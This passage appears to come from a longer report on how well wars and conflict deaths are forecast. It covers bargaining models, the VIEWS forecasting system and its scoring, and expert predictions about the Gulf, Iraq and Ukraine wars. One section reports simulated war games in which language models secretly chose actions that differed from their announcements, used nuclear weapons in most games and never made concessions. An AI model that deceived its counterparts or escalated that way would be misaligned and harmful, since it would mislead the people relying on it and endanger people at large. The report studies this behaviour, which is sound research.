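In one test he gave the model data from 1980 and had it predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. During the 1980s its average error was 16 points on a 100-point scale, twice the 8-point error from assuming no change. From 2001 to 2008 its average error was 19 points, compared with 29 from assuming no change. He ran the test after the outcomes were known, so it was not a real forecast. Many countries became more democratic after 1989, so assuming a steady drift towards democracy might also have been more accurate than assuming no change, but he did not report testing this.

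His other test used European Union decisions. On nine issues with complete data, the model's median error was 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for the weighted average of the starting positions. Across all 162 issues, the mean errors were almost identical, at 22.8% for the model and 22.5% for the weighted average. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the larger set is a poor test, because it lacks data on willingness to compromise and because EU members cooperate more than the model assumes. He may be right, but then the best evidence that the model's extra complexity improves its predictions comes from nine issues.

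Outsiders have only partly reproduced the original model. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, pieced it together from papers published over two decades, because his former company owned the code. They matched the general pattern of his results for the car standards, except for one chart that they believe he mislabelled. When they applied the same method to an example he published in 1997, their results were very different from his.

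Their version also gave unstable answers. The predicted delay was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after the next four, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. Anyone free to choose when to stop could have reported almost any of these. Changing one arbitrary setting, the chance that an unchallenged opponent stays put, moved some countries from one type of outcome to another. Scholz and colleagues may have misread parts of the method, so his own program may not have the same faults. But the published descriptions were not enough for others to check his record.

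The weighted average performed well, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the experts' inputs. Experts who predict poorly may still know what each side wants and how much it cares. If so, a planner could improve predictions considerably by asking experts for those facts and combining them with a simple formula.

### Why most experts thought Russia would not invade Ukraine

Knowing what the other side wants is not enough to predict what it will do if it sees the situation differently. In the winter of 2021–22, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, most of the published experts surveyed in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) considered a full-scale invasion unlikely. They usually argued that Vladimir Putin would not invade because he could see that heavy casualties, a difficult occupation and severe sanctions would weaken his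 hold on power.

The experts were largely right about the costs, and Driedger and Polianskii conclude that the Russian government had plenty of information pointing to them. The experts' mistake was to assume that Putin would weigh the risks as they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gains 10 points from victory and loses 10 from failure. An analyst who gives the invasion a 30% chance of success calculates an expected loss of 4 points and predicts that the leader won't invade. A leader who values the outcomes the same way but believes the chance is 80% expects to gain 6 points and invades.

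Driedger and Polianskii find signs of such misplaced certainty in Moscow. Defectors described officials who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, where other governments could freeze them, and its foreign minister later said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. Moscow's optimism had some basis, because the sanctions that followed its 2014 attack on Ukraine had largely spared oil and gas. Driedger and Polianskii also argue that, with each military operation since the mid-2000s, the government had become more willing to take risks.

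Much of this evidence appeared only after the invasion. Russia's earlier cyberattacks and assassinations abroad could have meant that its government was reckless, or that it had correctly judged it would get away with them. Analysts had better evidence that Russia was cautious, including research on how the country's elite protected its wealth and power. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had expected no invasion.

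They report that the forecasters who did better had considered several causes and stated their assumptions. But their study did not score probabilities, and any forecaster who hedged would look better once the unlikely event had happened. An analyst who gave an invasion a 20% chance may have been well calibrated even though the invasion happened.

Other experts did see the danger. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) examined what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between November 2021 and the day before the invasion, and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. German foreign policy officials told Michaels that they had still expected Moscow to hold back because it had so much to lose. Some had also distrusted the intelligence that the United States and Britain disclosed, because they didn't know its sources. The warnings show that outsiders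 could anticipate the attack, but not that these researchers are reliable forecasters in general, since Michaels studied a single crisis that ended in war and so couldn't count false alarms.

### War games between language models

Language models, AI systems trained to predict text, can play the opposing sides in a crisis much as Green's students did, and far more cheaply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to full-scale nuclear war, at 1,000.

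In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next move were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but it is hard to tell how skilled they were without a baseline, such as the average error from assuming that the opponent would repeat its last move.

The worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 had usually shown restraint, and its opponents came to expect it. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a wide nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Like many of the experts on Russia, Claude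 and Gemini expected past restraint to continue after the incentives had changed. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

The models were also much more likely to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None ever made a concession, even when losing. Earlier models behaved similarly in a war game described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Five models played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

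A model is a poor guide to what a real government will do if its choice depends on details that would not matter to that government. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test for this. A model advises a fictional nuclear power after nine fixed rounds of rising tension and makes one decision, which may be to launch. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the decision must come from the language.

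All three of these war games used invented crises, so there were no real decisions to check them against. The forecasts in Payne's study were about other language models, and being able to predict GPT-5.2 is no evidence of being able to predict a president. The closest comparison with people that Payne cites, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, also used a game. In it, language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

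Past crises could provide a real test of language models, but a model may have learned the outcomes from its training data (data leakage). Disguising the cases, as Green and Armstrong did, might reduce the problem, though a model trained on a great deal of history would probably recognise more of them than a student would.

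## Statistical models that predict where and how much people will fight

Conflict-forecasting models predict fighting from patterns in where and when past fighting killed people, whereas role-play and bargaining models are used to predict what each side will decide. Conflict-forecasting models are much easier to test. Researchers can check a bargaining model only when a negotiation ends, but a model that forecasts monthly deaths in each of 13,110 areas of Africa and the Middle East produces more than 157,000 checkable forecasts a year.

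### What goes in and what comes out

The best-known public system of this kind is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which is run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Each month it produces forecasts for up to three years ahead. According to Uppsala University, these cover every country, with more local forecasts on a grid for Africa and the Middle East. Each grid cell measures half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 by 55 kilometres near the equator.

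The inputs are large tables with a row for each country or grid cell in each month. The most important columns record past deaths there and nearby, and others describe the population, economy, climate, geography and political institutions. The model learns which combinations of these figures tended to come before violence and applies those patterns to the latest month. It predicts the number of deaths in fighting that involves at least one government, as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts them. That programme relies mostly on news reports, so it usually leaves out deaths in battles that no journalist hears about. VIEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) says that the system uses public data and that the team publishes evaluations of its accuracy. Outsiders can therefore check its record far more easily than Bueno de Mesquita's.

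In late 2025, PRIO (2025) published the VIEWS system's forecast for 2026, which included 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan. The Ukrainian figure was less than half the 59,600 deaths already recorded for 2025. VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative, and this one is also an average over possible futures, including some in which the war ends. If a war is equally likely to kill 60,000 people or stop at once, the average is 30,000 deaths, though neither outcome would produce that number.

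PRIO also reports that the system's predicted top ten included seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. It doesn't compare these results with a baseline, such as a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries, which might have done about as well because wars tend to last. The predicted top ten for 2026 did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing two months into the year.

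### A model in two stages

An average also hides the small risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one forecast gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while another gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, therefore asked forecasters for a full probability distribution. For each country or cell and each month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death counts, with more likely counts appearing more often.

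In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage hurdle model to produce probability distributions of deaths from fighting. The first stage estimates the chance that fighting will kill anyone in a given grid cell and month. The second stage, trained only on cell-months with at least one death, estimates how many people will die if anyone does.

Both stages use decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in a neighbouring cell last month. A single tree is unreliable, so the program builds many and combines their answers. Mittermaier and colleagues trained a separate model for each month from three to fourteen months ahead, because their data ended in April 2024 and the forecasts started in July. Training separate models for six regions, in case wars follow different patterns in different places,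 made the forecasts slightly worse.

The program combines the two stages by making a list of 1,000 possible death counts. If the first stage puts the chance of any deaths at 3%, the program draws 30 counts from the second stage's distribution and sets the other 970 to zero. If four of the 1,000 counts are above 100, the forecast gives a 0.4% chance of more than 100 deaths.

### Scoring a whole distribution

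The Brier score works for events that either happen or don't. For numbers of deaths, the VIEWS team uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect asks many yes-or-no questions at once: will there be no deaths, at most one, at most two, and so on? The forecast implies a probability for each answer, and the score adds up the squared gaps between these probabilities and the truth:

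CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number of deaths, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least as large as y and 0 otherwise. Because deaths come in whole numbers, the integral is a sum of Brier scores, one for each threshold, and a lower sum is better.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120 deaths. If nobody dies, A is off by 0.1 at each of the 101 thresholds from 0 to 100, so it scores 101 × 0.1² = 1.01. If 101 people die, A is off by 0.9 at each of those thresholds and scores 81.81. B is off by 0.5 at 120 thresholds in both cases and scores 30.

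| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die | Average if the two are equally common | Average if 101 people die in one case out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 | 9.09 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its score is the difference between that number and the actual number of deaths. Forecasting zero everywhere therefore gives an average score equal to the average number of deaths, and a single huge war can affect the average more than thousands of other forecasts. Between August 2024 and July 2025, for example, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine, more than three times as many as in any other country. Average scores from different years are hard to compare because they mostly reflect how many people died.

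### The 2020–21 competition

The VIEWS team has run two public forecasting competitions. For the first, teams had until September 2020 to predict how the number of deaths would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021. Fifteen teams took part, according to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022).

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues later wrote that, on common measures, most of the models were less accurate than a rule that always predicted no change. The organisers, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), had been more positive in an earlier summary, *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can...*. They said that the models could predict changes better than a baseline model, and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. The two accounts differ mainly because the earlier one compared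 the entries with a benchmark model that the organisers had built, while the later one used the no-change rule, which was harder to beat.

A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because it is nearly always exactly right. About 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months have no deaths. The competition also required single-number forecasts, which put cautious models at a disadvantage. A model that estimates a 1% risk of 200 deaths in a quiet country might forecast two deaths, which is slightly too high if peace holds and far too low if war breaks out.

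### The 2023/24 challenge

The organisers of the second competition asked for probability distributions. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, which ranged from neural networks and analyses of news articles to simple summaries of each country's past. In late June 2024, the teams submitted final forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes. They also produced test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data that ended the previous October.

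The organisers compared the entries with benchmarks that used only past violence. One, called Conflictology, takes the death counts from the latest 12 months of data and treats them as equally likely in every coming month. At country level, it averaged a score of 49.4 over the six test years, compared with 56.8 for forecasting no deaths anywhere. A benchmark that repeated the latest month's death count did much worse, at 158, mostly because it forecast the extreme death toll of October 2022 for every month of 2023.

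In February 2025, Conflictology was still ahead of every team at both country and grid level, according to PRIO. A model by Randahl and Vegelius, which treats countries as moving between a few states of conflict, came closest at country level. When the forecast period ended, Mittermaier and colleagues' models ranked first at grid level, but that ranking compared them only with the other teams, so it doesn't show whether they overtook Conflictology.

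The table shows how much a good model can add by comparing their main model with each test year's best past-violence benchmark at grid level.

| Year | Best benchmark (CRPS) | Mittermaier and colleagues (CRPS) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1443 | 0.1300 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.1068 | 0.1010 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.1230 | 0.1180 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.9279 | 0.9246 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1311 | 1.1274 | 0.3% |
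| 2023 | 0.2234 | 0.2147 | 4% |

The model had the best score every year, but by an average of only about 0.007 points. In 2021 and 2022, enormous death tolls in a few cells largely determined all the scores.

To test whether such a small gain matters, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of known quality. They started with nearly perfect forecasts, then swapped some of the forecasts for violent cells with forecasts for peaceful ones. Each 10% they misplaced worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027 points. On that scale, a gain of 0.007 is like getting another 3% or 4% of the violent cell-months right, which is a real but modest improvement. The model's lead was larger on a second measure, based only on the probability assigned to a range containing the actual death count. The model averaged 0.077, compared with about 0.09 for the best benchmarks in Hegre and colleagues' results (lower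 is better).

The gains came mostly from places where people were fighting. Among countries with at least one death in a given year, the model had a better average rank than any of the five benchmarks. Across all countries, it came fifth out of six on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The model always assigns some probability to violence, so it scores slightly worse than a forecast of "no deaths" in countries that stay at peace.

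### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose that 40 out of 10,000 cells will see violence next month, which is close to the historical rate for Africa and the Middle East. A model that catches 80% of the violent cells and raises a false alarm in 2% of the peaceful ones would produce 32 correct warnings and about 199 false ones, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 97.9%, lower than the 99.6% from predicting peace everywhere. For half of its warnings to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

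*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) describes a VIEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells had that many. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. Schincariol used this case to show the advantages of a rival model, so it may not be typical.

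How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do with the warnings. It may be worthwhile to have an analyst look into seven places to find one real danger, but it probably isn't worthwhile to send peacekeepers to all seven. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) gives a rule for when to intervene based on this trade-off. The more damage a war would do, the lower the risk at which a government should act. If interventions are less effective or forecasts less precise, it should act only in the few cases with the highest risk.

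### Old wars and new ones

Much of the apparent skill of these models comes from predicting that existing conflicts will continue or restart. Mueller and Rauh studied 2,112 outbreaks, defining an outbreak as any month with a battle death that followed a month without one. The monthly risk of an outbreak was close to 40% immediately after a conflict stopped, but only about 0.2% in countries that had been at peace for more than ten years. Almost 90% of the outbreaks came within two years of the previous fighting, which means that many were cases of fighting resuming after a lull.

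Outbreaks of fighting are so rare that even a well-founded warning will usually look like a mistake. If the normal risk is 0.2% a month and a model correctly identifies a country where it is ten times as high, the chance of an outbreak there next month is still only 2%, so 49 out of 50 such warnings will be followed by a peaceful month.

Mueller and Rauh used more than four million newspaper articles to try to predict outbreaks of conflict in countries without a recent one, which they call the hard problem of conflict prediction. Their program sorts the text into topics and measures each topic's share of a country's news. Where there has been recent fighting, the forecast depends mainly on the history of violence. In countries that have been peaceful for longer, it depends more on the news, including topics such as trade and business, which are associated with lower risk. They report that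 combining news with the history of violence can forecast these outbreaks.

They also quote a less encouraging result from Bazzi and colleagues, whose models of violence in Colombia and Indonesia "poorly predict new outbreaks or escalations of violence" despite unusually rich local data. These models were better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence would erupt, and Mittermaier and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own. Terrain and poverty hardly change from month to month, so they are little help in predicting timing. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the numbers in the model's forecast were zeros, but a significant number of people died.

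A map of dangerous places can help an aid agency decide where to store food. It is much less useful to a government that wants to know whether a strike next month will set off a war, because the answer depends on timing and the countries involved are often not already fighting.

### Newer models that use only past violence

Some newer models outperform VIEWS in their developers' tests while using far less information. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that learns only from where and when past violence occurred. It was better than the 2020 version of VIEWS at ranking places by their risk of each of three types of violence, which were fighting that involved governments, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians.

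Schincariol's model, ShapeFinder, also uses only past deaths. It treats a year of fighting in an area as a three-dimensional shape, with two dimensions for the map and one for time. The program then searches the historical record for similar shapes and bases its forecast on what happened next. It measures similarity by how much work it would take to turn one shape into the other, as if the deaths were piles of earth. Two wars can therefore match even if one spread faster or over a larger area. Schincariol reports that ShapeFinder was more accurate than VIEWS. Users can also look up the past cases behind each forecast.

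It is hard to tell how much progress these results represent. HydraNet was compared with a model about five years old, and neither comparison scored full probability distributions. The tests also used past data. Mittermaier (2026), in *The role of theory in conflict prediction*, describes the usual procedure, in which researchers set aside a recent period, build the model on earlier data and check its forecasts against that period. This works well if they check only once. But researchers already know how the period turned out, and may favour designs that happen to suit it. The 2023/24 challenge ruled this out by collecting forecasts before the events.

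If the results hold up, they suggest that economic and political data add little to short-term forecasts once a model has a detailed record of past violence. A plausible explanation from Mittermaier and colleagues is that past violence reflects many causes that nobody has measured directly. Vesco and colleagues had seen signs of this pattern in the first competition, where models with few inputs did particularly well if they captured how violence recurs and clusters.

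### Why a forecast of violence doesn't predict the effect of intervening

The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), although PRIO rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. PRIO is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about preventing food crises.

These forecasts can help a government decide where to pay attention, but they don't estimate how its own actions would change the fighting. The models learn from a history in which governments sent peacekeepers, supplied weapons and negotiated ceasefires, so their forecasts assume that governments will keep behaving much as they usually do.

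Suppose a certain kind of crisis leads to war 60% of the time without peacekeepers and 30% of the time with them. If peacekeepers have always arrived, a well-calibrated model will forecast a 30% chance of war. A government that keeps its peacekeepers at home because the forecast is fairly low will double the risk to 60%.

Factors used to explain wars don't always predict them well. Commodity prices are central to recent research on the causes of conflict, but Mueller and Rauh tested the prices of 60 commodities and found that they did not forecast outbreaks well. Prevention requires both a good forecast of where war is likely and an estimate of how much a given policy would reduce the risk. *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, notes that forecasts based purely on data don't indicate what form an intervention should take.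 It adds that publishing a forecast can change what happens, which makes the forecast harder to score, because a warning that leads a government to prevent a war will be recorded as a false alarm.

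## Forecasts of how past wars would go

A government planning a war wants to know how long it will last, what it will cost and what will happen when the fighting stops. Models trained on monthly death counts can't predict most of this, so officials rely on military planners, intelligence analysts and scholars. Many of these experts' forecasts survive from before the 1991 Gulf War, the 2003 Iraq war and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

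### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. While the United States assembled a coalition to drive the Iraqis out, American officials and scholars argued over how many US soldiers would die. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) collect many of their estimates.

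| Forecaster | US soldiers killed | Killed and wounded | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Third Army personnel staff | No separate figure | 20,000 in the first five days | Probably planning tables and computer war games |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | 1,049 to 4,136 | 3,344 to 16,059 | Computer model of combat |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | 1,000 at the low end | 4,000 to 10,000 | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 |
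| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel | 590 | 3,337 | Model based on past battles |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Under 1,000 | No figure | Judgment of how good each army was |
| **Outcome** | **147** | **504** | |

The outcome figures come from the Los Angeles Times (1991) and cover combat throughout the 43-day war. Just under 400 Americans died when accidents are included, according to Brookings' *Counting Casualties*.

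Third Army's forecast was about 40 times too high. Even the lowest totals from Epstein, Posen and Dupuy were six to eight times too high. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Third Army's operations officer had predicted three to four weeks, Posen about 20 days, and Mearsheimer a week or less.

Anderson, an Army major, describes how planners could arrive at such large numbers. An Army manual listed the percentage of its soldiers that a division would lose each day in different kinds of operation, based mainly on the First World War and the Korean War. For an attack on a fortified zone, it gave battle losses of 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. Over five days, a division of 15,000 would therefore lose nearly 2,900 soldiers, and seven such divisions would lose about 20,000. This calculation does not account for how well the enemy fights, though Third Army may have reached its figure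 another way.

Dupuy's firm had compiled data on hundreds of twentieth-century battles, and in his model he tried to quantify leadership, morale and training as well as troops and weapons. This may be why his estimate was among the lowest, although it was still far too high.

Some of the error came from a plan that the army never carried out. The early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack on the Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Partly because of concern about casualties, the Bush administration chose a flanking attack with a larger force instead. The early estimates were in effect conditional on a frontal attack, and they may have helped to prevent one. The change of plan doesn't explain the error in later estimates, however. In mid-February 1991, well after the change, Army personnel staff were still forecasting 20,000 casualties in five days.

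The forecasters also did not foresee that the coalition would bomb for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground, or that many Iraqi soldiers would then barely fight. Epstein told The Seattle Times (*Prophets And Losses*, 1991) that the result had not humbled him, because the Iraqis had not resisted and "if war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply". That is a fair defence of the model's equations, but a president deciding whether to attack needs to know whether the enemy will resist. *The Perfect Enemy*, a later study of the war, criticises even well-known explanations of the American victory for paying almost no attention to Iraqi morale.

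Dupuy is often credited with the best numerical forecast, but it is unclear which of his forecasts to count. In December 1990 he told Congress that he expected no more than 2,000 casualties, with fewer than 500 killed. His book, published the following month, gave the total of 3,337 shown in the table, for a war of 30 to 42 days. The Seattle Times reported that he had predicted at least 1,300 deaths and up to 15,000 casualties. After the war, Dupuy scaled the book's estimate down to five days of fighting and got 540, within about 4% of the official total that Anderson uses. That calculation helps to show whether his model had the right daily rate of losses, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate, because he also had to forecast the length of the war.

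The strategist Edward Luttwak told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. He later explained that he had wanted the military to rely on air power and had never intended to give his real estimate. He said advocates offer a forecast only if it helps their cause. A score for his forecast would therefore reflect his tactics as well as his judgment.

In January 2003, Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* concluded that nearly all of the scholars' estimates had been too high, but generally more accurate than the Pentagon's. The scholars also correctly predicted a short war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam, so their estimates would have been useful to a president who only needed to know whether the war would be another Vietnam.

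The coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, was instead too optimistic about the aftermath. He told Congress in June 1991 that at the end of the war he had expected Iraqis to depose Saddam Hussein quickly, but Saddam stayed in power for another 12 years.

### The 2003 Iraq war

American forces reached Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in March 2003. The most important forecasts were about what would happen next and how much it would cost.

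Before the Iraq war, economists disagreed about its cost partly because they were measuring different things. *The Economic Costs of a War in Iraq*, published by Brookings, separates the cost to government budgets from the cost to the world economy, including effects such as a rise in the oil price. When a congressional committee asked Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, about keeping troops in Iraq at a cost of $100 billion a year, he doubted that the effect on the economy would be "more than modest", reasoning that Iraq was not Vietnam or Korea.

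The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought that existing estimates of the Iraq war's cost were too low. He pointed out that people had underestimated the costs of earlier wars, and he worked out scenarios for both a short war and a long, difficult one. Nordhaus in effect started from a base rate, while Greenspan judged the case by its own features. Nordhaus was right to worry about a long war, since American troops stayed until 2011 and the US government spent hundreds of billions of dollars. One war can't show that his method is generally better, though anyone who had assumed a short war would have missed most of the cost.

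The most detailed forecasts of the aftermath came from inside the government. Two months before the invasion, the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, completed two classified studies. One, *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), covered the following three to five years. Its analysts based their forecasts on Iraq's history and politics, without a formal model, and asked three outside experts to review a draft.

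They expected building a democracy to be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They saw "a significant chance" that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it, and they expected people who had suffered under Saddam to take revenge on his supporters. They thought Iraqis would welcome order and basic services at first but would not accept an indefinite occupation. They thought the country was unlikely to split apart.

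The second study, on the wider region, warned that al-Qaeda would probably try to exploit the transition with hit-and-run attacks on Americans, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus's *Report Comes Out On “Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq”* (2007). It also warned that former members of the regime might ally themselves with terrorists or wage a guerrilla war, and that some Iranian officials might use their contacts among Iraq's Shia and Kurds to stir up opposition to the American presence.

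Much of this happened, though Iraq did not break up. Former regime members and al-Qaeda both took part in an insurgency, a sectarian civil war followed, and Iran armed Shia militias.

The analysts did worse on some other points. They counted the weakness of political Islam inside Iraq as one of the main advantages for building a democracy, but religious Shia parties dominated the country's first elections. They also estimated that Iraq could raise its oil output from 2.4 million to 3.1 million barrels a day within three months, but output took years to reach that level. This forecast was not simply wrong, because it was conditional on the oil facilities surviving the war largely unharmed and on Iraq resolving any problems in organising its oil industry. Sabotage and disorder kept those conditions from lasting.

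These studies can't be properly scored for accuracy, because they give no numerical probabilities and often say only that something "could" or "might" happen. A long list of dangers will also usually include several that come true. But the studies' central judgments were specific enough that they would have been wrong if Iraq had become a stable democracy in two years with little violence.

Officials received these warnings before the invasion. Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in the committee's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report on “Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq”* (2007) that the warnings had gone to the highest levels of government and that the administration "didn't plan for any of them". According to The Nation, Dianne Feinstein, another senator on the committee, complained that its report should have stated outright that many of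 the predictions had proved correct. Both were Democrats criticising a Republican administration, but their criticism is consistent with Friedman's account that senior officials put little effort into assessing the long-term risks.

Better forecasts alone might not have changed the outcome. The National Intelligence Council's analysts deliberately made no projections about the policies of an occupying force, so they could warn that Iraqis might fight each other but could not estimate how much a larger force or a faster handover of power would reduce that risk. Officials who took the warnings seriously would still have needed forecasts of each plan's effects to choose between plans.

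The same intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, and that failure became much better known than their warnings about the aftermath. People who judge the agencies by their work on weapons would trust them too little on Iraqi politics, but the warnings alone would make them seem more reliable than they were.

### Ukraine from 2022

Most outside experts thought Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine. Western intelligence agencies foresaw the invasion, but they and many of those experts misjudged how the war would go. Cohen and O'Brien (2024) write in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* that prominent analysts at leading research organisations confidently predicted that Russia would defeat Ukraine within weeks. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes a pre-war forecast that Russian forces would overrun Kyiv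 within hours.

Kyiv never fell, and the Russian army withdrew from its outskirts after about five weeks. The war was still going on more than four years later. According to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, about 1.4 million Russians had been killed or wounded by 2026, including up to 450,000 killed. In April and May of that year, Russia lost more territory than it gained.

Eliot Cohen, a political scientist, and Phillips O'Brien, a historian, were among the first to demand an explanation from the analysts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later published their longer study of the failure, *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien 2024). The historian Hew Strachan lists eight mistaken assumptions in its introduction.

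Several forecasts of how Russia's invasion of Ukraine would go came from comparing the two armies' troops and equipment, often starting with the counts in *The Military Balance*, an annual publication. In late 2020, Russia had 900,000 active troops and Ukraine 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one. But Russia had gathered only about 175,000 soldiers near the border by the end of 2021, fewer than Ukraine had under arms. The front was roughly 1,000 kilometres long, so even if all of them had stood in the front line, there would have been only about 175 per kilometre.

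Analysts also treated Ukraine's size as a weakness, because its army could not cover the whole country. Strachan replies that the distances were a bigger problem for the invader, as they had been for Napoleon in 1812 and Germany in 1941. The ground around Kyiv was wet and wooded and had not frozen by late February, so Russian columns had to stay on the roads.

Some analysts expected a quick Russian victory in Ukraine followed by a long insurgency, as the United States had experienced in Afghanistan and Iraq. Before the Gulf War, others warned of another Vietnam. In both cases, experts may have relied too heavily on a vivid recent war. In Green and Armstrong's research, experts did best when they could think of at least two similar cases.

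Better information about Ukraine's army was available. British, American and Canadian teams had spent years training Ukrainian soldiers and had seen how well they could fight. According to Strachan, Britain filed its trainers' reports as records of defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how Ukraine would perform in a war. The trainers' knowledge didn't reach the forecasters. This differs from 2003, when policymakers received the forecasts but they had little effect.

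Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid it received before the invasion, because some analysts said the war would end too quickly for weapons to make a difference. If Ukraine had fallen for lack of weapons, the pessimistic forecasts would have helped cause the defeat they predicted, and analysts might have taken the result as proof that they were right.

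Analysts of the Russian military have disputed parts of this criticism. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) accepts that Russia did far worse than most of them had anticipated, but warns against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian power from a badly planned invasion. On a podcast summarised by CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, some of these analysts said that combat performance is hard to predict and that Russia's initial plan had ignored the military's own doctrine, its exercises and even the basic principle of having a single commander. On this view, the analysts had described the army correctly, but its leaders then failed to use it properly.

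The two explanations lead to different lessons. If the army was weak, analysts should have looked harder at its training, corruption and supply problems. If the plan was the main fault, they needed information about decisions that few people in Moscow knew about, and more study of tanks and troop numbers would not have helped. The original plan alone does not easily explain the years of costly fighting that followed. But Ukraine also received large amounts of Western weapons during those years, which makes it hard to judge the pre-war forecasts by the later fighting.

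Even if the critics are right about why the analysts were wrong, they don't explain why the analysts were so sure. An analyst who knew that combat performance was hard to predict could have given Russia a 70% chance of taking Kyiv within a month, which would have left room for a bad plan or unexpectedly strong resistance. Cohen and O'Brien find the experts' certainty as remarkable as their error, and their criticism of that certainty is the more damaging part of their case.

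### What retrospective studies can prove

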